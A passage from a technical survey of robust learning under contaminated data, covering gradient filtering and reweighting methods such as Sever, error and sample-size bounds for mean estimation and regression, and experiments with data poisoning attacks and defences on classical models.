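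For other problems, ordinary stationary points can be arbitrarily bad even when ε is tiny, and Zhu and colleagues give linear regression as an example. They replace the gradient with a "generalized quasi-gradient", which assigns each point a score. Any scores will do if they guarantee that the current weights are within a constant factor of the best whenever shifting weight towards the good points wouldn't lower the average score. Low-regret methods such as multiplicative weights can then use the scores as if they were a gradient.

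Regression needs two such scores. The first controls how heavy the tails of the inputs are. The second is (y − θ·x)²(v·x)², where θ is the current fit. This is the squared component of the point's gradient along v, as in Sever, but here v maximises the variance of the gradients relative to that of the inputs.

### Reweighting gradients during a fit

Zhang and Singer apply these ideas to the generalized method of moments, which fits a model by matching averages. They reweight the gradients rather than the moments partly because there are far fewer parameters than moments. One of their experiments, on five-dimensional data, has 780 moment conditions up to the fourth order but only 32 parameters.

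Their algorithm, spectral gradient reweighting, keeps the centre fixed while the game is played:

1. Start with the geometric median of the gradients, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, as the centre.
2. Play T rounds of the game around this centre. The first player picks a mixture of directions, using a matrix exponential of the covariances from all rounds so far. The second makes a multiplicative update and applies the cap.
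3. Average the weights over the T rounds. If the resulting norm is below a chosen limit, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the centre to the new weighted mean and go back to step 2.

The centre may be wrong at first, but each pass improves it. Suppose it is a distance e from the mean of the good gradients. Equal weights on the good points then have a norm of at most σ² + e² around that centre, so the best weights do at least as well. By the bound on weighted means, the new centre is off by at most

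α(σ + √(σ² + e²)) ≤ αe + 2ασ, where α = √(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

Zhang and Singer prove a bound of this form, with extra terms for sampling error and for stopping the game after finitely many rounds. The factor α is below 1 exactly when ε is below 1/3. At ε = 10%, α is 0.35, so a centre that starts 10σ away is within 1.25σ after four passes. With more passes, the bound approaches 1.1σ. At ε = 30%, α is 0.87 and the bound levels off at about 13σ.

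The number of rounds needed for the theoretical guarantee can be very large. The error from stopping the game after T rounds is at most 4ν(√(log(1/(1 − ε))/T) + √(log p/T)), where p is the number of parameters and ν is the squared distance between the two gradients furthest apart. With p = 10, ε = 10% and ν = 100, it takes over half a million rounds to bring this bound below 1. An adversary can make ν arbitrarily large by planting one gradient far from the others, unless the learner first prunes extreme points.

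To fit a model, Zhang and Singer run a standard optimiser and recompute the weights every few iterations, separately for each order of moments. If the optimiser ends close enough to the true parameters θ*, the final error is at most

(2/λ*)·(Σₖ aₖ(δₖ + α√Cₖ) + δ_opt).

For moments of order k, aₖ is their weight in the objective, δₖ measures how far the mean of the clean gradients can differ from its true value under reweighting, and Cₖ is the limit on the norm at which reweighting stops. The term δ_opt is the length of the gradient when the optimiser stops. The curvature of the matching objective at θ* is λ*, and the factor of 2 allows for the curvature falling by half near θ*.

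### What the experiments show

The first experiments test the reweighting alone, on 600 artificial gradients in ten dimensions. The good gradients have a variance of 1 along their widest direction and 0.14 along their narrowest. The planted ones form a tight cluster 8 units from the true mean along the narrowest direction. As the contamination rose from 0 to 40%, the error of the plain mean grew to about 3.2. The error of the reweighted mean stayed within 0.0001 of the error from averaging only the good gradients, and the planted points never kept more than 0.03% of the weight. Contamination of 40% is above the theory's limit of 1/3, but a tight, distant cluster is easy to detect.

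The algorithm needs a value for ε. With the true share at 10%, Zhang and Singer tried several guesses:

| Assumed ε | Average error of the weighted mean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.420 |
| 10% | 0.086 |
| 12% to 20% | 0.086 to 0.089 |

Guessing ε too low causes error because the weights are capped. With an assumed ε of 5%, no weight can exceed 1/570, so the 540 good gradients can hold at most 94.7% of the total. The other 5.3% has to go to planted points 8 units away, which shifts the mean by 0.42. Guessing too high added almost no error here, but it lets the algorithm discard more good points, which could matter when they are harder to tell from bad ones.

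In the second set of experiments, Zhang and Singer fit a mixture of two Gaussian clusters to 1,000 five-dimensional observations, after replacing some of the observations with widely scattered outliers. In some runs they also added measurement noise of a known size. The table gives relative errors, averaged over five runs. A value of 1 means the error is as large as the quantity being estimated. The unweighted method here accounts for the known noise.

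| Data and method | Cluster proportions | Cluster centres | Cluster covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with or without reweighting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Outliers, no reweighting | 1.15 | 1.52 | 38.5 |
| Outliers, reweighting | 0.07 | 0.52 | 2.46 |
| Outliers and noise, no reweighting | 1.40 | 1.62 | 27.5 |
| Outliers and noise, reweighting | 0.23 | 0.47 | 2.18 |

Reweighting did not reduce accuracy on clean data, and it cut the errors sharply on contaminated data. But the errors in the centres were still about ten times larger than on clean data, and the errors in the covariances were more than twice the size of the covariances themselves. Zhang and Singer also compared their method with expectation-maximisation, the usual way to fit such mixtures. Their method was clearly more accurate when the outliers filled a box off to one side, but the difference was less clear for the scattered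 outliers in the table.

### Soft weights or hard removal?

The main advantage of soft weights is that they make the filter's guarantee certain instead of probable. In the 100-point example, where a random threshold could remove all the data, the soft filter of Zhu and colleagues finishes in one round, removing 1/81 of the weight from each good point and all of it from each bad one. In general, good points lose no more total weight than bad ones. With 10,000 points and ε = 1%, good points lose at most the equivalent of 100 points, whereas the proof for random removal allows a loss of up to 1,000. A soft weight can also be read as the probability that a random filter would have kept the point.

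Soft weights can also make an early mistake reversible. Zhang and Singer's method, unlike Sever, can restart from equal weights whenever it recomputes them.

Both approaches need tuning. Sever needs σ but not ε. Methods that cap the weights need ε, or an upper bound on it, and those that stop at a set norm also need something like σ. Multiplicative updates also require a step size small enough for the largest score, so one extreme point can force the step size to be very small. The soft filter avoids this by scaling each step to the current highest score.

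Hard removal usually takes less computation. It shrinks the data set, and any existing learner can train on what is left. Soft weights keep all n points in every later fit and need a learner that accepts weights. Recomputing the weights at every training step would also take as much computation as robust gradient descent. Zhang and Singer reduce this by freezing the weights between updates, but their optimiser must discard its curvature estimate at each update, and their method still took longer than the unweighted fits. A mixture of directions adds more computation, because the matrix U has a row and a column for every parameter. This matters little with 32 parameters, but with 10,000 the matrix has 100 million entries.

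## How small can the error be made, and how much data does it take?

Filtering and reweighting both leave an error proportional to σ√ε. With 1% bad data, that is a tenth of the gradient spread σ, ignoring constant factors, and collecting more data does not reduce it. No algorithm can improve on this rate if the spread is all we know about the honest data. Smaller errors are possible when the honest data has thin tails, although fast algorithms do not always achieve them.

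### Why √ε is the limit when only the spread is bounded

Suppose we want the mean of a quantity whose standard deviation is at most σ. Under distribution A, the quantity always equals 0. Under distribution B, it equals 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε. Both standard deviations are at most σ, and the means are 0 and σ√ε.

If the truth is A, an adversary can plant a fraction ε of the points at σ/√ε. The data then looks exactly like clean data from B, where those points are genuine. The learner has to give the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least ½σ√ε in one of them. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two cases look the same at any sample size.

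An adversary who can also delete points can cause twice as much error. B and its mirror image, which has the cluster at −σ/√ε, become identical if the adversary replaces the cluster in each with zeros. The cluster's share must be slightly below ε, so that a random sample rarely contains more cluster points than the adversary can replace. The two means are 2σ√ε apart, so any estimate is off by at least σ√ε for one of them, or 0.1σ when ε = 1%. An exhaustive search for a resilient subset guarantees an error of about 0.2σ, which is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

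Sever covers mean estimation, so the same limit applies to the parameters it returns. The reweighting method of Hopkins and colleagues achieves an error of this order with about d log d/ε examples.

### What thinner tails allow

The lower bound depends on how far a rare cluster can be from the mean. With bounded kth moments, a cluster containing a fraction ε of the data can be at most σ/ε^(1/k) away, so it shifts the mean by at most σε^(1 − 1/k), the same rate as for resilience.

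Gaussian data does not contain a far-off cluster, but some error is still unavoidable. Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 2.5ε apart differ in only about a fraction ε of their mass. An adversary who changes that fraction can make one look like the other, so any estimate of the mean has an error of at least 1.25ε for one of them.

A filter doesn't automatically benefit from thin tails. Planting a fraction ε of the points at distance a from the mean adds about εa² to the variance. If the filter tolerates excess variance of order σ², then a can be as large as σ/√ε, however thin the tails of the honest data are.

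The filter can do better only if it is given the variance of the honest data in every direction, so that it can react to a small excess. Deleting a fraction ε of Gaussian data with variance 1 changes its variance by only about ε log(1/ε), so the filter can flag any excess much larger than that. The planted points can then be only about √log(1/ε) from the honest mean, and they shift the mean by about ε√log(1/ε), or 0.02 at ε = 1%. Efficient algorithms achieve this rate for Gaussian data with known covariance. Knowing the covariance doesn't help without thin tails, since distribution B and its mirror image have the same variance.

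If the covariance is unknown but higher moments are bounded, an algorithm can check those moments instead. This is much harder than checking variances, because no fast method is known for finding the direction with the largest fourth moment. Sum-of-squares algorithms get around this when the moment bound is certifiable, meaning that the gap between its two sides can be written as a sum of squared polynomials, which proves that the gap is never negative. A semidefinite program can search for such a proof, but the program is very large. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the only known ways to beat √ε are these computationally expensive methods and strong assumptions such as Gaussianity. They list improving Sever's error with less computation as an open problem.

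### Linear regression

Suppose y = w*·x + e, where e is noise with standard deviation s. For the loss (y − w·x)², the gradient is

−2(e + (w* − w)·x)x.

At the true parameters w*, the gradient contains only the noise term −2ex. Elsewhere, it has a second term that is proportional to the distance from w* and contains the input twice, so the gradient spread grows with that distance.

Sever can be run repeatedly on shrinking regions. In the proof, each run turns a search radius r into a new radius of at most b + r/4, where b depends on the noise, the contamination and the curvature. If b = 0.1 and the starting radius is 1,000, the upper limits on the next radii are about 250, 63, 16, 4.0, 1.1, 0.38 and 0.19. These limits approach 0.13 whatever the starting radius.

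Some condition on the tails of the inputs is necessary. *Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) proves that bounded variance is not enough, even without noise. For example, let x be 0 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise 1/√ε or −1/√ε, so that its variance is 1. An adversary who moves the rare points to (0, 0) makes a slope of 1 indistinguishable from a slope of −1. The fourth moment of x is 1/ε, so a fixed bound on fourth moments rules out this example when ε is small enough.

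With more moments, the noise term ex determines the achievable error. If the noise and the inputs are independent and each has k bounded moments, their product also has k, and the rate is ε^(1 − 1/k). If the noise can depend on the inputs, both can be large at once, so their product is only guaranteed to have k/2 bounded moments, and the rate is ε^(1 − 2/k). Bakshi and Prasad prove that both rates are optimal and achieve them in polynomial time for certifiable distributions. With k = 4 and ε = 1%, independence reduces the error from about 0.1s to 0.03s, ignoring constants.

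### How many examples regression needs

According to *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best possible error for Gaussian inputs with known covariance is of order s(√(d/n) + ε). The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second term comes from the adversary and doesn't depend on n, so more data hardly helps beyond about d/ε² examples.

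The original analysis of Sever requires far more examples, about d⁵/ε², which is 10¹⁹ when d = 1,000 and ε = 1%. Much of this comes from one step of the proof, where the share of inputs on each side of every hyperplane must be accurate to within ε/d². Estimating all these shares to within τ takes about d/τ² examples, which is d⁵/ε² when τ = ε/d².

Later proofs avoided this step but often still needed about d² examples. An input in d dimensions typically has length √d, so its component along its own direction, raised to the fourth power, is d². One example therefore adds d²/n to the average fourth power in that direction. To keep this average bounded in every direction at once, n must be about d².

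*Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) reduced the requirement to about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this is 100,000 examples. The paper uses robust gradient descent, which reweights the gradients at each step and moves against their weighted mean. This allows the set of good examples to depend on the current parameters, so the proof can leave out the few examples with extreme gradients at that point. The error is of order s√ε if the inputs have bounded fourth moments and vary about equally in every direction.

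If the inputs have Gaussian-like tails and identity covariance, one extra step improves the error to about sε log(1/ε). Half the mean gradient at parameters w is then exactly w − w*. After reaching an error of s√ε, the method estimates this difference once more on fresh data and subtracts it from w. This estimate is more accurate than the earlier ones because the gradients vary much less near w*.

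Pensia, Jog and Loh instead filter only the inputs and then minimize a classical robust loss such as Huber's. The filtering is needed because that loss limits the effect of a large residual but not of a large input.

The table gives the rates without constants, and the last column also omits logarithmic factors. Errors are in units of σ for means and s for regression. The fourth row requires inputs that vary about equally in every direction.

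| Task and honest data | Possible in principle | Efficient algorithms | Examples they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, bounded variance | √ε | √ε | d/ε |
| Mean, k bounded moments | ε^(1 − 1/k) | ε^(1 − 1/k) if certifiable, otherwise √ε | d^O(k) if certifiable, otherwise d/ε |
| Mean, Gaussian, known covariance | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Regression, four input moments, bounded noise variance | √ε | √ε | d/ε |
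| Regression, k moments, independent noise | ε^(1 − 1/k) | ε^(1 − 1/k) if certifiable | d^O(k) |
| Regression, k moments, dependent noise | ε^(1 − 2/k) | ε^(1 − 2/k) if certifiable | d^O(k) |
| Regression, Gaussian inputs, known covariance | ε | ε log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Regression, Gaussian inputs, unknown covariance | ε | ε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² |

These results assume that the clean examples are independent. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (*RobustLDS*, 2026) study a system observed over time, in which each state depends on the one before. When an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the time steps, chosen in advance, the error bound includes a term of order √(dε), which grows with the dimension d. They don't expect this to be the best possible rate for the system's parameters alone.

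### Inputs that vary unevenly

The learner in the last row of the table needs d² examples because it first estimates the covariance of the inputs. It then rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction. Without this rescaling, the error depends on the condition number K, which is the largest variance of the inputs along any direction divided by the smallest.

If the inputs are scaled so that their largest variance is 1, a robust estimate of the gradient at distance t from w* is off by about t√ε, even without noise. But along a direction where the inputs vary little, the true gradient may be only about t/K long. Gradient descent makes reliable progress only if t√ε is smaller than t/K, so ε must be below about 1/K².

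A 2021 algorithm that alternates between fitting and filtering, as Sever does, weakened this condition to ε below about 1/K, with an error of order s√(εK). At ε = 1%, this raises the largest manageable K from about 10 to about 100, ignoring constants. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian inputs the same algorithm needs only about d/ε⁴ examples, instead of d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴. The new bound is linear in d, but at ε = 1% it is lower than the d²/ε² examples needed to learn the covariance only when d is above 10,000.

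### When the honest data has heavy tails

A distribution can have bounded variance while a sample from it has a large spectral norm. Suppose each point lies at distance √d from the origin, in either direction along one of d perpendicular axes chosen at random. The variance is 1 in every direction. But if we draw 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, the sample variance along an axis is roughly the number of points on it. Some axes have no points, and the fullest typically has six or seven. Deleting about 2% of the points, so that no axis has more than three, reduces the largest variance to about 3.

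This works in general because, as Charikar and colleagues showed earlier, there is very probably a subset of half the samples whose variance is bounded in every direction. For the full sample, a classical result bounds the expected largest variance only by about σ² log n. The extra log n factor comes from a limited number of samples, which an analysis can leave out even though they are genuine.

Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their proof for classification, leave out inputs longer than 80√(d/ε), which make up at most a fraction ε/6,400 of the distribution when its variance is at most 1 in every direction. With about d log(d/ε)/ε examples, the remaining inputs very probably have a second moment of at most 2 in every direction. By the deletion inequality, leaving out so few points changes the mean very little.

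Heavy tails also matter when nobody has tampered with the data. If the variance is σ² in every direction, the smallest error that an estimator of the mean can achieve with probability 1 − δ is of order σ(√(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n)). For d = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1%, this is about 0.13σ. If we assume only bounded variance, the plain average is guaranteed only an error of at most 3.2σ. Hopkins and colleagues show that reweighting the averages of small groups achieves the better rate up to a constant.

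### Are the remaining gaps computational?

When known efficient algorithms don't reach the best possible error, a better efficient algorithm may exist that nobody has found, or there may be none. Much of the evidence that there is none concerns restricted classes of algorithms. Statistical query algorithms use estimates of the averages of functions over the data distribution, rather than individual examples. Simulating one such estimate with a small error τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Low-degree algorithms compute a polynomial of the data, usually of degree about log n.

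The lower bounds for these classes, which include many standard methods, are proved unconditionally. It is only conjectured that the bounds extend to all efficient algorithms, and there are known exceptions. For example, no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn parity functions, which compute whether the sum of a hidden set of bits is odd, but Gaussian elimination learns them easily from noise-free data.

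For regression with Gaussian inputs of unknown covariance, Adil and colleagues prove that when εK is below a constant, an efficient statistical query algorithm needs about d² examples to achieve an error well below √(εK). Earlier work had shown this for constant K. The exact requirement is d² divided by √K and by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε. At ε = 1%, that factor could be around e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, so the bound is too weak to be useful in realistic dimensions. It is meaningful only when ε is at least about 1/log d.

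When εK is large, Adil and colleagues prove a low-degree bound, using an example in which the covariance of the data is uninformative. The honest inputs have variance 1/K along a hidden direction and 1 along all others. The adversary adds points with a variance of about 1/ε along the hidden direction, which brings the total variance there to 1. The added points also cancel the correlation between inputs and responses. All averages, variances and third moments then match those of pure noise. The construction is possible only when εK is at least 1 − ε, which is close to where the fast algorithm's guarantee stops.

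No low-degree test can distinguish this data from noise with far fewer examples than the smaller of dε²K² and ε²d². With d = 1,000,000, K = 1,000 and ε = 1%, both are 100 million, or 100 examples per dimension, up to logarithmic factors. With less data, an efficient algorithm may do little better than setting all the coefficients to zero.

A larger gap arises when the adversary can change responses but not inputs. A bad response distorts the slope less when its input is large, so with one input variable the learner can reduce the error by fitting only the points with the largest inputs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues extend this idea to many dimensions. Their error is of order s(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d)), which goes to zero as the data grows, even if ε stays fixed. With ε = 10% and a million examples per dimension, the error is about 0.03s instead of 0.1s. But their method searches through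 every direction. They prove that statistical query algorithms can't improve on order sε without exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers, and they prove a similar low-degree bound. By contrast, when the adversary can only add complete examples and the covariance is known, a fast algorithm achieves the optimal order of error.

Other evidence rests on conjectures about all efficient algorithms. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* argues that several natural ways to beat √ε under bounded moments would also solve the small-set expansion problem. The problem is to decide whether a network has a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is the conjecture that it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks with such a group from networks where most of the links from every small group lead outside it.

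The hypothesis appears to still be open, since *Flows in High Degree Places* (November 2026) states one of its results as conditional on it. The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of that conjecture, which an OpenAI model found and OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture isn't known to imply the hypothesis, so the proof doesn't settle it. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month, but none of the lower bounds here depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

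Charikar and colleagues cite proofs from 2009 that learning a linear classifier is NP-hard when any fixed fraction of the data is bad, so this hardness result assumes only that P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the number of misclassified examples and allow any distribution of inputs. They don't rule out Sever's guarantee for classification, which bounds the hinge or logistic loss under conditions on the inputs.

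## How well does filtering work on real data sets?

The guarantees so far hold only up to constant factors, which are too large to predict how well a filter will do on a given data set. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore tested Sever on two artificial data sets and two real ones. They planted outliers in the training data and measured the resulting model's error on separate test points.

### The tests

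Two of the tasks use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The artificial one has 5,000 training points with 500 features. The real one uses 3,084 training points with 410 features from the ChEMBL drug-discovery database to predict protein activity levels. The other two tasks use support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss. One is artificial, again with 500 features. The other is a spam filter for Enron emails, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features.

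Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with six alternatives:

- removing nothing
- removing points whose inputs are far from the average input
- removing points with a high loss
- removing points with long gradients
- removing points whose gradients are far from the mean gradient
- RANSAC, an older method that fits the model to many random subsets and keeps the best fit

Removal by distance from the mean gradient is the closest competitor to Sever. It differs only in using the full length of each centred gradient instead of the component along the top singular direction. RANSAC is unlikely to succeed with this many features. If 10% of the data is bad, a random set of 410 points has about a 2 in 10¹⁹ chance of containing no outliers. RANSAC did poorly even when Diakonikolas and colleagues used the test error to pick its best fit.

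These tests use the simpler version of Sever, which removes a fixed share of the points in each round. For regression, it removes a share ε/2 in each of four rounds, which in total is about twice as many points as the adversary planted. For classification, it centres the gradients and removes points separately in each class, and it removes a larger share when one class is rare. If one class makes up a quarter of the data and ε = 1%, it removes 4% of each class, which is enough to include every outlier even if they are all in the smaller class.

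These settings depend on the true ε, which a real user would have to guess. The competing filters also used the true ε. The strength of the penalty on large coefficients came from the clean data, which a real user wouldn't have.

### Regression outliers that pass every simple check

For the regression tasks, Diakonikolas and colleagues designed outliers that make the model predict zero for every input. At w = 0, the gradients of the real points add up to −Σyᵢxᵢ. Suppose the adversary plants m points, each with input Σyᵢxᵢ/(βm) and response −β, for any β > 0. Each planted point then has gradient Σyᵢxᵢ/m at w = 0, so the m planted gradients cancel the real ones and w = 0 becomes the best fit.

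A rough calculation for the artificial data shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length 1, the adversary plants 500 points, and β = 1. The sum Σyᵢxᵢ then has length about 5,000, so each planted gradient has length 10.

| At w = 0 | Median real point | Planted point |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 22 | 10 |
| Size of the prediction error | 0.7 | 1 |
| Length of the gradient | 15 | 10 |
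| Outlier score | 0.2 | 100 |

The planted points look ordinary by the first three measures. Their gradients all point the same way, though, so only about eight of the 5,000 real points would have higher outlier scores.

With fewer planted points, each one needs a larger gradient. At 2% contamination, the planted gradients would need a length of 50, which is unusual enough that simpler checks would start to catch them. In the experiments, the attack worked only when outliers made up at least about 2% of the artificial data or 5% of the drug data.

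Just above those levels, Sever did much better than the alternatives. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter, because they mainly removed good points, which increased the outliers' share of the remaining data. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack on the drug data to do as much damage to Sever as possible, Sever's error remained fairly small.

On the drug data with 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. Sever was a modest improvement, since the outliers added 0.19 to its error and 0.28 to that of the best alternative.

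### Attacks on data cleaning

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked classifiers protected by five ways of cleaning data before training. Three of these defences remove points that are far from the centre of their class, far from it along the line between the two class centres, or far from their nearest neighbours. A fourth removes points with a high loss, and the fifth uses a singular value decomposition of the inputs. Despite these defences, adding 3% of poisoned data raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

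The attacks put many planted points in almost the same place, so that each has close neighbours and doesn't look isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class support vector machine, an attack that uses only two distinct points can do as much damage as one that spreads its points out. The attacks also treat the defender's checks as constraints and search for the most harmful points that still pass them.

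Searching for those points directly is slow, because the attacker must work out how the model would train on each candidate set. One attack avoids this by first choosing "decoy" parameters, which have a low error on the training data but a high error on the test data. It then finds points that make training end at those parameters. The attacker can also require the planted points to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, so that a defense that removes high-loss points misses them.

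Koh and colleagues found that penalising large coefficients more heavily can make a model more vulnerable to planted points, even though the penalty limits the effect of any single point. A planted point stops influencing the training of a hinge-loss classifier once the model fits it well, but a strong penalty can prevent the model from fitting it, so its influence continues.

The singular-value defence that these attacks beat uses inputs and removes points that lie far outside the main directions of variation, whereas Sever uses gradients and removes points that lie far out along the main direction. Planting many copies of one point helps an attack get past a nearest-neighbour check, but the copies have identical gradients, and Sever can easily find a group of long, identical gradients.

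Diakonikolas and colleagues ran these attacks with many settings and recorded each method's worst result. On the artificial data, they tried 56 versions at each level of contamination. Sever's error never exceeded 9.05%, compared with 5.8% for clean training data. The attack that was most effective against removal by loss raised that method's error above 30% with only 1.5% outliers, while Sever's error stayed close to 5.8% under the same attack.

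The table gives the worst errors on the spam data. A model trained on clean data had an error of 3%.

| Outliers | Rounds of removal | Sever | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |
| 3% | 2 | 13.53% | higher than Sever |

No single attack defeated all the alternatives, and some of them did well in particular cases. But each did badly against at least one attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. Sever's worst case here also covers only the attacks tested, which were variations on attacks against other defences. An attack designed specifically for Sever might do more damage.

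### Outliers that stay hidden

At 3% contamination, Sever's error was at most 7% in 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined. The other six attacks caused much larger errors. In these, the first model classified some of the planted points correctly and beyond the margin, so their hinge loss and gradients were zero. The filter misses such points until removing other planted points changes the model.

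A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has one parameter w and predicts the sign of wx. Every point is labelled +1, so the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − wx), and training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty of 62.5w². There are 100 honest points at x = 1, and an adversary plants 11 points at x = −10 and five at x = −21. Training gives w = −0.08, which misclassifies every honest point.

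| Points | Gradient at first fit | Score at first fit | Gradient at second fit | Score at second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest, x = 1 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 11 planted, x = −10 | 10 | 98 | removed | removed |
| 5 planted, x = −21 | 0 | 0.01 | 21 | 439 |

At first, the five points at x = −21 have lower scores than the honest points. After the filter removes the other 11 bad points, the fit moves only to w = −0.04, because these five are enough to keep w negative. They now have by far the highest scores, so a second round removes them, and w rises to 0.8. If the filter had instead removed the 16 highest-scoring points at once, it would have taken the first 11 and five honest ones, and w would still be negative.

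Diakonikolas and colleagues fixed the problem in the spam data by removing the same total share of the data in three rounds instead of two. The error was then at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

They added this round after seeing the test errors, though, which a user with no clean test data couldn't do. The version of Sever in the theorem avoids this problem by continuing until the gradient spread is small enough, but it needs a suitable σ.

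### Many points with a small effect each

In the tests above, the number of planted points is at most 10% of the number of clean points, and in most tests it is 3% or less. An attacker who controls a whole network of sensors might be able to change far more of the data, but each point only slightly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies this case on four tables of data about loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. The training sets have 253 to 9,868 points and 13 to 88 features, and the attacker controls up to 45% of the points.

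The attacker chooses poisoned points to raise the model's error while keeping them close to the clean data, and an adjustable weight sets the balance between these goals. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence is in use, so the attack isn't tailored to Sever.

In most cases, Sever worked well when the share of poisoned points was low and worse when it was high. The same was true of TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the lowest loss. When the attacker cared mainly about stealth, most of the defences that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested led to worse predictions than using no defence, though these attacks did less damage to an undefended model.

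Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poisoned points pull the model so far towards them that the clean points have the larger errors or gradients, and a filter then removes the clean points. The theory also offers little protection at this level of contamination. The proof for Sever covers only about 3%. Even if the gradients have an ordinary spread σ, the deletion inequality allows 40% of the points to shift the mean gradient by up to 0.82σ.

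The experiment is a harsh test for Sever for two reasons. The data has at most 88 features, while spectral methods help most in high dimensions, where simpler checks fail. Also, every defence that needs a preset removal share, including Sever, removed 40% of the points regardless of how many were poisoned. If 5% of the points were poisoned, this removed at least 37% of the clean ones. Losing so much clean data may explain some of the harm from using a defence.

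A fixed share is a problem for any defender who doesn't know ε. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) argue in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that a practical defence shouldn't depend much on guessing ε correctly and shouldn't damage an unpoisoned data set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require guessing ε. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and uses that uncertainty to decide which observed values to reject. It did better than most of the other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the points were poisoned.

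### Filtering by loss

Filtering by loss takes less computation than filtering by gradients, because the learner computes only one number for each example. In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) protect each step of training by computing the losses of a random group of examples and updating the model with one of the lower-loss examples. Unlike Sever, their method never removes an example permanently, so one with a high loss now can still be used later.

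Filtering was tested on regressions and classifications with 200 artificial points. In the regressions, errors were lowest when the share of examples kept was close to the true share of clean data. Always choosing the example with the lowest loss worked badly because the model already fits that example almost perfectly, so its gradient is close to zero and training stalls.

In *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) reduce the weights of examples with a high loss instead of excluding them. In one test, they fitted a linear regression to 1,000 points and added large random errors to between 0% and 90% of the responses. Their method predicted better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time and whose estimates fluctuated because of the outliers. But gradient descent on the full data set, with no protection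 against outliers, also found the right answer. The errors were as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancelled out.

Neither paper compares its method with Sever, and these tests could not show much difference because large random errors in the responses are easy to spot by their loss and do limited harm even when they stay in the data. Filtering by loss fails when an adversary coordinates the outliers so that the model fits them well, as in the tests of Diakonikolas and colleagues. For measurement errors that are unrelated to one another, filtering by loss may be good enough, and it takes less compute.

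### What the filter removes by mistake

Filtering risks removing good data. In the drug-activity test with 10% outliers, four rounds of filtering removed more than 600 points, although the adversary had planted only about 300. At least 300 of the removed points were therefore real, or about a tenth of the original data.

Removing real points isn't always harmful. When Diakonikolas and colleagues planted only a few outliers in the drug data, every method had a lower test error than a model trained on the original, uncorrupted data. They think the original data contained a few natural outliers, which every method removed. The lower test error doesn't show whether those points were measurement mistakes or correct measurements of unusual compounds.

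The distinction matters more when the unusual points are records of people, as in the genetic data from an earlier section, where a related filter removed some genuine ones.

The average test error may not reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose a treatment has the effect y = x for 980 patients and y = −x for the other 20, where x is 1 or −1. The best single slope is 0.96. At that fit, the majority have gradients of −0.04 and the minority have gradients of 1.96, so a filter that removes the 2% of points with the largest gradients removes exactly the minority, and the slope rises to 1.

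| | Squared error with everyone included | Squared error after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Minority | 3.84 | 4 |
| Average over all patients | 0.078 | 0.080 |

The average hardly changes, even though the minority no longer affects the model at all. Diakonikolas and colleagues report only averages over the whole test set, so their results don't show whether the model got worse for any group.

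In this example, the minority stands out only because the model can't fit both groups. If the data records which group each patient belongs to, and the model allows a separate slope for each group, the model fits every patient exactly. All the gradients are then zero, so the filter removes no one. It is therefore worth checking whether a missing feature explains a cluster of high-scoring points before discarding them.

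## How far can dropping a few points change one particular fitted model?

To check whether a conclusion depends on a handful of people, we can ask how much the fitted model would change if a few people were left out of the data. Average test error doesn't measure this. The question concerns one data set and one fit, so it needs no adversary and no assumption about where the data came from. The deletion inequality gives a general limit on this change, and using more of the data gives sharper limits.

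### Estimating the effect of particular points

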